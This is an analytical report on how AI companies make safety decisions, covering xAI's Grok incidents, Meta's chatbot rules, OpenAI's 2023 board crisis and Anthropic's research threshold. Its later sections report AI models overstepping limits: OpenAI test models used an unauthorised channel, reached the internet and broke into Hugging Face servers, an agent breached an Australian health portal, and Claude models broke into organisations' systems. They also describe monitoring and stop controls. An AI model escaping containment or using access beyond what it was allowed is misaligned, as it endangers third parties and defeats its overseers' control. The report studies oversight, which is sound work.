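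Press interviews are weak evidence of how widespread these views are, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Before each major release, a board could find out by anonymously asking staff who know the model whether they think it is safe enough. The result would not be binding, but directors would know if they were approving a release against the advice of most of their own experts.

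### Ways to make dissent count

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how a warning can fail to reach the people making the final decision. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA's managers questioned the advice, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew it over their engineers' objections. All seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

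NASA's launch teams already had the "no-go" rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues admire, but it didn't help because nobody polled the engineers who objected. An AI company that polls only its team leaders before a release could make the same mistake. It should let the people who ran the tests answer for themselves.

#### Assigned challengers

A company can appoint someone to argue against each major decision. Disagreeing takes less courage when it is part of the job. But the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments published in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions with a genuine dissenter than with someone assigned to disagree. People may discount an argument if they know the speaker was told to make it. A company would probably do better to give the role to someone who already has doubts, along with the time and access to investigate them.

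#### A worker's right to halt

Toyota lets workers stop the assembly line and forbids anyone to punish them for it. The protection matters as much as the right. At an AI company, a right to stop a training run would mean little to an engineer who could be fired for using it.

The comparison with a factory has limits. A worker who spots a badly fitted door can show it to a supervisor, who will usually agree within minutes, and a mistaken stop does little harm. But people can disagree for months about whether an odd result means that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's engineers took two months to understand the unauthorised traffic, so a right to halt would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it on weak evidence. A company could allow short stops on suspicion, perhaps for a day, and require stronger evidence to extend them.

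#### Pay that does not depend on release

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against reviewers who depend on the people they review. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts. Both firms collapsed. NASA, by contrast, has a separate team with its own managers and budget check software that could endanger astronauts. To test whether a reviewer is independent, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the reviewer and who pays the reviewer's pension.

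Few people inside an AI company would pass that test. Employees often receive much of their pay in shares, which may fall in value if a release is late. Paying safety reviewers in cash would weaken their incentive to avoid delays, but the company might struggle to hire good reviewers when other jobs offer shares that could make them rich. It could instead let reviewers keep earning their shares for a fixed period after being dismissed, so that a manager could not threaten them with losing those shares.

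Evidence from other industries gives these measures limited support. The famous cases are mostly disasters that somebody had warned about, and people easily forget the warnings that proved wrong. Cars and rockets also fail in ways that engineers have studied for decades. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the theories behind their proposals do not prove the proposals will work. A company could begin to find out whether they do by keeping every warning, including those it rejected, and checking a year later which ones were right.

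## Read decisions taken at founder-controlled companies

Enough is public about AI products at xAI and Meta to reconstruct several safety decisions. For each, an assessor should ask what the company decided, who decided it, what record exists, who objected and how long a correction took.

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, and a sound decision at either company would rarely have made the news, so the cases cannot show how often founders decide badly. The evidence also varies in quality. A lawyer or regulator can question the identifiable people behind company statements, court filings and testimony. Unnamed employees may be telling the truth, but outsiders can't check how much they saw or whether they bear a grudge.

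### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok replies publicly to posts on X, formerly Twitter, which xAI bought in March 2025. That year, xAI had to undo three changes to Grok's instructions.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. In July, it praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

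| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was decided | Grok should ignore some criticism of Musk and Trump | Grok should give a set answer on a political topic | Grok should be blunter and match the tone of the posts it answered |
| By whom | An unnamed employee who asked nobody first, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin | An unnamed person who bypassed the review of prompt changes, according to xAI | Unknown |
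| What record exists | The prompt and Babuschkin's posts on X | xAI's statement of May 15 | Published prompts and xAI's statement of July 12 |
| Who objected | Users, afterwards | Users, afterwards | Users and Jewish groups, afterwards |
| How long correction took | Unknown, though Babuschkin said it was immediate once users complained | Less than a day | About 16 hours |

Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved in the February change. He thought the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompt. Users did catch the problem, but xAI had allowed one employee to change a product that millions of people use without asking anyone.

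After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. It did begin publishing the prompts, so in July outsiders could see that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and that it deleted this line once the antisemitic posts appeared.

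xAI later gave a different main cause. It said that an update had brought outdated code back into use, and that this code gave Grok extra instructions and made it echo extremist posts. If so, the published prompts did not show outsiders everything that Grok was told to do.

xAI did not call the July change unauthorised. Perhaps someone reviewed it and missed the danger, or perhaps the checks promised in May did not cover that code. A decision record would show which. Musk's role is also unclear. He had announced on July 4 that Grok was much improved, and afterwards he wrote that it had been too eager to please users, but neither post shows whether he knew about the new instructions.

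xAI corrected each change quickly once people noticed. But it had three such incidents in five months, which suggests that it was better at removing bad instructions than at stopping them from getting through.

### The release of Grok 4 without a safety report

On July 9, the day after the antisemitic posts, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. It did not publish a system card.

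| | Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| What was decided | To release the model without publishing its safety test results |
| By whom | Unknown, although Musk helped present the launch |
| What record exists | A statement by the company's safety adviser, and a model card dated August 20 |
| Who objected | Outside researchers, after the release |
| How long correction took | Six weeks |

Nolan reported that xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without disclosing any safety testing. Google and OpenAI had published some of their reports late, but most leading developers had released at least some safety information about their most powerful models. xAI had not joined the voluntary commitments that several companies made at the White House in 2023, but at the 2024 Seoul summit it had promised to be open about its models' abilities and the results of its risk assessments.

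Hendrycks, the safety adviser, said xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks worked for a competitor, but an independent assessor would have asked the same questions.

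The model card answered some of these questions in August, but it could not show whether anyone with authority over the release had read the results before July 9, or what they would have done if the results had been worse. In his lawsuit, Kim says he asked a research leader that month for stronger biological tests. An assessor could ask xAI for that exchange and the dates of the test runs.

Some faults appeared soon after Grok 4's release. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompts and published the new wording. Testers might have caught these faults before the launch by asking the model a few simple questions with its search tool switched on.

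### Sexualised images of real people

In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy" mode to its image generator for more sexual material. In late December, X made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs other people had posted, and many users asked it to undress the people in them. The Jerusalem Post (2026), carrying a Reuters report, described images of women and sometimes minors in revealing bikinis or underwear, or in degrading poses. One group of researchers estimated the number of sexualised images at about 3 million.

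| | Image editing |
|---|---|
| What was decided | To let X users alter other people's photographs with Grok, without effective limits on sexualised results |
| By whom | Unknown, although unnamed sources describe Musk as hostile to tighter limits |
| What record exists | Public announcements, Musk's posts and SpaceX's later disclosures to investors |
| Who objected | Safety staff beforehand, according to unnamed sources, and then victims, lawmakers and regulators |
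| How long correction took | About three weeks for the main restrictions, which did not fully work |

On January 9, X limited Grok's image features in public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On January 14, the company announced measures to stop all users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and said it would block such images where they were illegal.

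That day Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. He added that Grok was meant to refuse illegal requests and that the company fixed any failure immediately. He did not address the wider complaint, which was also about the many pictures of people in underwear or swimwear.

The restrictions reduced the number of sexualised images but did not stop them. Later in January, Reuters journalists told Grok that the people in their test photographs did not consent, and it still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests. The Jerusalem Post reported that NBC News found Grok still generating sexualised images in public that April, including some of actors and pop stars.

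#### What unnamed employees told reporters

In January 2026, CNN cited a source who said Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive censorship of Grok, and reported that several safety staff had left in the weeks before the surge in images. The following month, the Washington Post reported that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, and that xAI had only two or three people working on safety for most of 2025. If true, these accounts make the image decision much worse, because they suggest that managers were warned before the harm occurred. No document made public so far shows who received the warnings or how they replied.

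The staffing figure has more support because it matches Kim's testimony to the New York City Council. But the testimony may not be independent, since Kim could have been one of the paper's sources or known them. The figure also depends on which jobs count as safety work.

In February, Musk answered criticism of the small safety team by writing that safety was everyone's job and that a separate department would only reassure outsiders. He has a point, because a department without authority can give a false impression of control. But somebody still has to decide whether to launch an image tool, and if safety is everyone's job, it may be hard to identify who should have stopped the launch.

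### What SpaceX told investors and the New York City Council

When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to describe these problems to investors. According to PC Gamer, it told them that Grok had modes "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", giving as examples "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice conversations. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reported that SpaceX warned that these features could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation.

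SpaceX also disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent, or to show children in sexual contexts. It said it could lose access to some markets, as had already happened. The warning shows that SpaceX knew about the danger in May 2026 and kept the modes, with some added safeguards and charges for access. It is not a forecast, because companies have to list such risks. Companies need not identify who decided to accept the risks they list.

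As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. American accounting rules generally require a company to do this once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. The sum covers other disputes too, so an assessor can't tell how much of it SpaceX expected the images to cost.

SpaceX may not have told investors enough about who was running xAI. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's IPO filing didn't mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SpaceX also omitted Musk's remark in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group owned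 no SpaceX shares and was mainly concerned about the value of xAI's assets. The departures also matter to a safety assessor, because people who could explain the decisions of 2025 no longer work at xAI.

#### Testimony under subpoena

The New York City Council wanted AI companies to answer questions in public on October 5, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, according to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX did not agree, so Council Speaker Menin issued the company a subpoena, her first, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026). SpaceX sent a witness only to the follow-up hearing on October 16, after what Menin described as the threat of further legal action.

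Menin told the witness, Castillo Madrid, that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how this was possible when Grok was supposed to have "strict controls". Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into that instance, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). The account comes from the council's own news release, and one image cannot show how often the controls fail. Still, the company had announced nine months earlier that it would prevent such edits, and its witness could not explain the failure.

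SpaceX had weeks to prepare its witness for questions about the most widely reported problem with its AI. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, complained that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about guardrails and protection for whistleblowers. Her criticism covered the whole industry, so it does not prove that founder control caused SpaceX's weak testimony.

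#### The safeguards in Grok 4.7

SpaceX had announced new safeguards before it testified. When it launched Grok 4.7 on September 21, it said the model had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests about biology and hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

Kim says he asked for better biological safeguards in July 2025, so these results suggest progress on a danger he had raised. Neither benchmark covers sexualised images. The results also do not show whether anyone at SpaceX could have delayed the launch if the scores had been poor.

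### Meta's written rules for chatbots

Meta's mistakes are much better documented. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children but ruled out some more explicit language. Court documents released in 2026 gave details of a related decision about whether minors should have access to companion chatbots at all.

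| | The chatbot standards | Minors' access to companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What was decided | Which answers were acceptable, including some romantic conversation with children | To let minors use companions without a control that parents could use to turn them off |
| By whom | Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist | Zuckerberg, according to staff messages |
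| What record exists | The standards, which Meta confirmed were genuine | Emails, messages and a meeting summary from early 2024 |
| Who objected | Unknown | Safety staff |
| How long correction took | Unknown, because the date of the rule is not public. Meta removed the passages in August 2025 | About 19 months until Meta announced parental controls |

The standards gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers and explained the difference. Meta's lawyers, policy staff and engineers had all approved them, but they still included a rule that Meta could not defend once outsiders read it.

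Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. This is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved the document, unless they signed off on 200 pages without studying every example. Either explanation is a reason for assessors not to be reassured by the number of signatures. When several departments approve a document, each may assume that another has checked the difficult part.

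The standards fell short of a proper decision record, because Reuters' account does not include any objections or identify one person responsible for the rule about children. With a fuller record, someone might have had to defend that rule. But good documentation doesn't guarantee a good decision, because a decision owner can write down a bad reason and go ahead.

The document helped with the correction. Meta could not dispute what its own rules allowed, and it removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, before the story appeared. It had not yet revised some other passages that Reuters had questioned. Nobody outside xAI has seen a document showing what its staff had decided about photographs of real people, so journalists had no written rule to challenge.

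#### Zuckerberg's part in the decision about minors

The court documents come from New Mexico's suit accusing Meta of failing to protect children. The state argued that Zuckerberg had rejected his safety staff's advice. In January 2026, Reuters reported on the internal messages the state had filed as evidence.

The messages show a more complicated decision than the state's summary suggests. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as people under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed. A message the next month reported that Zuckerberg sided with the safety staff in wanting to forbid these chatbots and to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

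According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, Zuckerberg thought Meta should in other respects be less restrictive than his staff had proposed and should stress choice and "non-censorship". In March, an employee wrote that the team had pushed hard for parental controls but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

That phrase is as close as the public evidence comes to identifying a founder as the decision owner, but it is third-hand, because an employee was repeating what the group's leaders had said about Zuckerberg. An assessor would want a message from Zuckerberg himself, or testimony from someone who heard him decide, because managers sometimes invoke a founder's name to end an argument and junior staff may have no way to check.

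Stone accused New Mexico of choosing documents selectively. He said even these showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic ones. The messages support him on both points but don't explain why Meta refused to give parents a control.

Reuters had already reported in August 2025 that, according to two anonymous people, Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious about companion chatbots and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on his instructions. The meeting summary later gave these claims some support because it also described him as wanting fewer restrictions, but it did not confirm the scolding.

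Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, 19 months after the employee's message. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. By then the company was facing lawsuits and political pressure, so the dates alone don't show whether Zuckerberg had changed his mind about the original objection.

### What founders have done better

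A founder can reverse a policy in a day. In December 2022, Twitter, which Musk owned, announced a ban on links to several rival social networks, and he withdrew it by that night after users protested. This was not a safety decision. The nearest example from AI is from July 2025, when Grok made antisemitic posts and xAI switched off its replies after about 16 hours. xAI did not say in its account of the incident who gave the order. No public document shows Musk or Zuckerberg personally reversing an AI safety policy within a day.

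The image scandal is a better test because it required a decision about the product, and Musk was posting about it at the time. He could have disabled the feature at once, but the company took about three weeks to impose its main restrictions.

Zuckerberg is the best example of a founder accepting a financial loss. In November 2017, after Russian interference on Facebook, he told investors that spending on security would reduce profits, because "protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits". The following July, Facebook's shares fell 19% in a day after it forecast slower growth and higher costs, including more spending on safety and security. Zuckerberg kept his job and the spending continued. Investors could have put more pressure on a chief executive they could remove, although a hired chief executive might have made the same choice after such a scandal.

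Neither company has a comparable public example from frontier AI. Meta may have lost some chatbot use by suspending teenagers' access, but the amount is unknown, and lawsuits gave the company another reason to act. SpaceX's $530 million reserve is a large cost, but it results partly from a safety failure rather than from caution.

Founders have sometimes been easy to identify as the people responsible. In April 2018, Zuckerberg told the United States Senate that he had started Facebook, ran it and was "responsible for what happens here". In 2026, French prosecutors summoned Musk personally over allegations that included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, and he did not appear. Neither man risked being dismissed by his shareholders, so any serious penalty would have to come from a court, a regulator or the market.

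## Read decisions taken where directors can remove the chief executive

OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive without a controlling founder's consent, and they dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned as chief executive five days later. The five questions used for xAI and Meta also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. More of the evidence for these two companies is sworn testimony and technical reports, although the companies wrote much of it themselves.

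### What OpenAI's directors knew before they acted

In 2022, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board that was meant to review new models before either company released them. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval.

Kevin Roose reported the test in the New York Times in June 2024, drawing on the account of Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

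OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India by chance. According to Keach Hagey, a journalist who published a biography of Altman in 2025, an employee stopped a director after a long board meeting and asked about the breach, which Altman had not mentioned in the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

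Toner has since testified that she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, report that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

| | GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Removal of Altman, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What was decided | To try the model on the public before the joint safety board had reviewed it | To dismiss the chief executive |
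| By whom | Unnamed people at Microsoft | Four of the six directors |
| What record exists | Microsoft's later confirmation and journalists' accounts | A short public statement, a long private memo and sworn testimony |
| Who objected | An OpenAI employee, afterwards | Almost all the staff, and investors, afterwards |
| How long correction took | No known correction. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 | The removal lasted five days |

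The India test was small, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. It matters because the joint board had the authority that critics want such bodies to have, and Microsoft went ahead without its approval. OpenAI's directors could not protest because nobody had told them about the test.

### Why the removal of Altman failed

The directors had a written case against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, told the court in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for them, RTÉ reported. In an earlier deposition, he described a 52-page memo based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it to the independent directors in a form that would disappear because he feared it would leak. He admitted he had relied on Murati's account of some events without checking it with the other people involved.

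Almost nobody outside the board had seen this material. In their public statement, the directors mentioned a "deliberative review process" and Altman's lack of candour but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chairman, did not take part in the meeting. By his account, Murati was the only senior manager who knew about the decision in advance. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

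In Fan and Nguyen's account, by November 18, one day after the dismissal, the directors reportedly wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On November 19 they replaced Murati, their interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming service Twitch. On November 20 Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. In their letter threatening to leave, which came out that day, staff wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one.

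Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to quit believable. Without the offer, hundreds of people would have had to find jobs separately, and some would probably have stayed. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to have a chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Murati signed the letter three days after the directors promoted her. Sutskever signed it too, although he had helped remove Altman.

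Altman returned on November 22 with a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman did not get his seat back at first, which was a partial win for the directors, but he rejoined the board the following March.

#### What later inquiries added

OpenAI's new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the episode, and published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work.

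At the 2026 trial, former director Toner said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", not a single event, according to Newsday. Murati complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman told the jury there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

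The witnesses against Altman gave broadly matching accounts under oath, which gives their evidence some weight. But the accounts are not fully independent, because much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati. Most of the witnesses had also lost their positions in the dispute or have since left the company. The trial's outcome does not show whether the directors were right to remove Altman, because the court did not have to decide that question. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims were about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose.

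Even if WilmerHale was right that product safety was not the reason for Altman's removal, the dispute matters for safety decisions because directors cannot judge whether a model is ready if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them. OpenAI's directors had full legal power but were in a weak position to use it. They depended on Altman and a few colleagues for information, they had not prepared the staff or a successor, and OpenAI's largest funder was willing to hire all of its employees.

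The directors might have done better by commissioning an outside inquiry first and publishing at least one example of what they had found, but a longer process would have given Altman more time to organise against them. An assessor can look for safeguards that a board sets up long before it needs them, such as regular private meetings with safety staff and an agreed temporary successor. The assessor can also check how long the company could operate if its main funder withdrew.

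OpenAI's staff might not take the chief executive's side next time. In 2023, the employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast. By late 2026, many employees doubted that the strongest models were safe to release, so a board that wanted to slow down might have had far more support.

### The 2026 incident at OpenAI

Public accounts don't show whether OpenAI's directors knew of any warning before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Staff on call had to make the first known decision about whether to stop the tests.

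An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that a model under development was communicating through a channel it was not supposed to use, and that models had reached the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about related activity. The on-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

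A service the models had been misusing broke down on July 4. The security team opened an incident the next day, made repairs and let the tests resume. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling this incident did not know about the unauthorised channel or understand why it mattered. Within about a week after the team opened the incident, the models were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they eventually ran their own code on 41 servers. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after another alert, and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the following day.

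| | Letting the tests continue, June and July | The pause announced in August | The pause from September 20 to October 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was decided | To keep testing after the June alert, and to restart after the July repairs | To stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks and hold back the largest planned run | To stop training and testing the most capable models |
| By whom | On-call staff in June, and unnamed people in July | Unknown | Unknown |
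| What record exists | OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation | OpenAI's public statements | OpenAI's public statements |
| Who objected | Nobody on record, although a team had seen warning signs in May | Unknown | Unknown |
| How long correction took | 22 days from the June alert until OpenAI began stopping the tests | The pause followed the July incident by weeks | Staff stopped the activity that led to it after about two and a half hours |

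The July restart was the decision that most needed a record. If the people who approved it had been required to list earlier warnings, someone might have asked the team that saw the traffic in May. An escalation path would also have sent that team's observation to whoever was responsible for the tests. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

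OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but it did not use them on these tests. Possibly nobody thought of that earlier choice as a safety decision. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so the real advantage could be smaller.

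OpenAI's record of the incident is much fuller than anything xAI has published about Grok. OpenAI released a dated timeline and admitted missing early signals. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. But OpenAI wrote its report after the event, when it had reasons to be thorough. State attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, and Alabama's had sent a subpoena. The report is also much better on what the models did than on who made the decisions.

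#### What the board's safety committee did

The Safety and Security Committee should have the most to say about such an incident. Fortune (2025) published an interview with its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a week after California and Delaware made his oversight a central part of their agreements with OpenAI. He would not say whether the committee had ever used its power to halt a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

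On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in and announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). Two days later, Brockman avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). "Oversight" could mean anything from reading a finished report to directing the inquiry. Outsiders do not know when Kolter first heard about the warnings from May, or whether the committee asked for either pause.

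An assessor with access to the committee's papers could answer both questions quickly. The date the committee first received a report about the models' behaviour would be especially useful. If that date is after July 19, the committee had no opportunity to prevent the break-in, whatever its formal authority.

### The two pauses and a delayed release

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In its later account, the company wrote that "we implemented a pause" without naming who ordered it. At about the same time, Altman told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. He evidently supported the pause in public, but that does not make him its decision owner.

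The second pause began on September 20, when an agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the work stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

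This response was far quicker than in the summer, when warning signs went without a proper response for weeks. It may still have missed the 30-minute limit for top-priority alerts that OpenAI had announced in August. An assessor should ask what priority this alert had. If it was the highest, the responders took about five times as long as they should have, unless they first mistook it for a false alarm.

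The public evidence does not show who ordered the September pause either. An assessor therefore cannot name a decision owner for either pause, even though both were cautious decisions that delayed the company's work and cost it money. A good decision without a known owner is hard to repeat, because outsiders cannot tell whether it depended on a rule or on how one executive felt at the time.

#### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

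On September 28, eight days after the second pause began, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. This is the company's best-documented response to internal criticism. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had not done enough to stop that from leading to unauthorised behaviour.

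By the standard that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, this is the most encouraging event of the year at OpenAI, because people objected before a release and the company changed its plan. A senior employee also explained the reason under her own name. The delay was a commercial disadvantage, since Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day, an obvious occasion to launch a model.

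The same dates also fit a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI may have been cautious because it was unusually convenient that week. Brockman was expected at a White House meeting on AI that Tuesday, and the companies were under pressure to show that they could control their products. The researchers' written objections, if they exist, would show whether the decision came before these political concerns mattered, and whether Jain made it herself or announced somebody else's decision.

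### The breach of an Australian government portal

OpenAI was slower to tell some of the people its models had affected. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

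| | The Australian portal |
|---|---|
| What was decided | When to tell the Australian government about the breach |
| By whom | Unknown |
| What record exists | OpenAI's later disclosure and statements by the Australian government |
| Who objected | The Australian government, afterwards |
| How long correction took | About three months from the breach until the government knew |

The important missing date is when somebody at OpenAI first recognised the breach. If that was in September, OpenAI had a monitoring problem and told the government reasonably quickly. If it was in June or July, somebody either decided to wait or failed to pass the information on, and an assessor would want to know who. In the Hugging Face case, by comparison, OpenAI told the company and the public within about a day of making the connection, although Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

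Companies understandably investigate before they notify anyone, because first reports are often wrong. But a government that runs a health database may have logs to preserve and weaknesses to repair, and it can't start until it knows about the incident. The board's power to dismiss Altman did not speed up notification. A fixed deadline for telling the owner of an affected system would have, and any company could adopt one.

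### OpenAI's new release reviews

In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. A model must pass one review before it leaves the closed research environment for everyday use by employees, when it can access the company's source code and internal messages. It must pass another before release to customers. Each review covers the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it.

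The review before internal use may be the most valuable addition. OpenAI describes moving a model out of the closed environment as a major change in risk, and before doing so it now tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. A company that reviewed models only before public release would have missed the summer's incident, because the main model involved was never intended for release.

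OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. This improves technical control, but most of the delay on September 20 came while people were deciding what to do, and the new control does not speed up that decision.

Human oversight has changed less under the new system. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. As 日本時事新聞 explains, any employee can now propose that the company publish an incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements. Previously, the group mostly made recommendations. For each of the other reviews, an assessor should ask who signs it and whether that person's refusal is final.

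It is too early to know how strict the reviews are. In September, OpenAI called a full safety case for frontier training an "aspirational north star", so the reviews will use something less rigorous for a while. After six months, the company could publish how many models it had reviewed, how many it had delayed and how many it had changed as a result.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

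By restricting Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic had already shown that it could be cautious without being forced to. Its record later in the year is more mixed. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the search. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and publishing what it found, but it noticed the break-ins only after a competitor's accident prompted it to check.

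A harder decision concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build better models, their abilities may grow faster than people can test them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for this acceleration, which the company can meet by either observing the speed-up or expecting one.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended registration statement for its flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

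| | Anthropic's research threshold |
|---|---|
| What was decided | That expected progress was fast enough to meet the threshold |
| By whom | Unknown, although the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions under the 2025 policy |
| What record exists | The amended registration statement, the risk report of August 2026 and METR's assessments |
| Who objected | METR, which criticised the August report |
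| How long correction took | About three months from the August report |

Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate, based on internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

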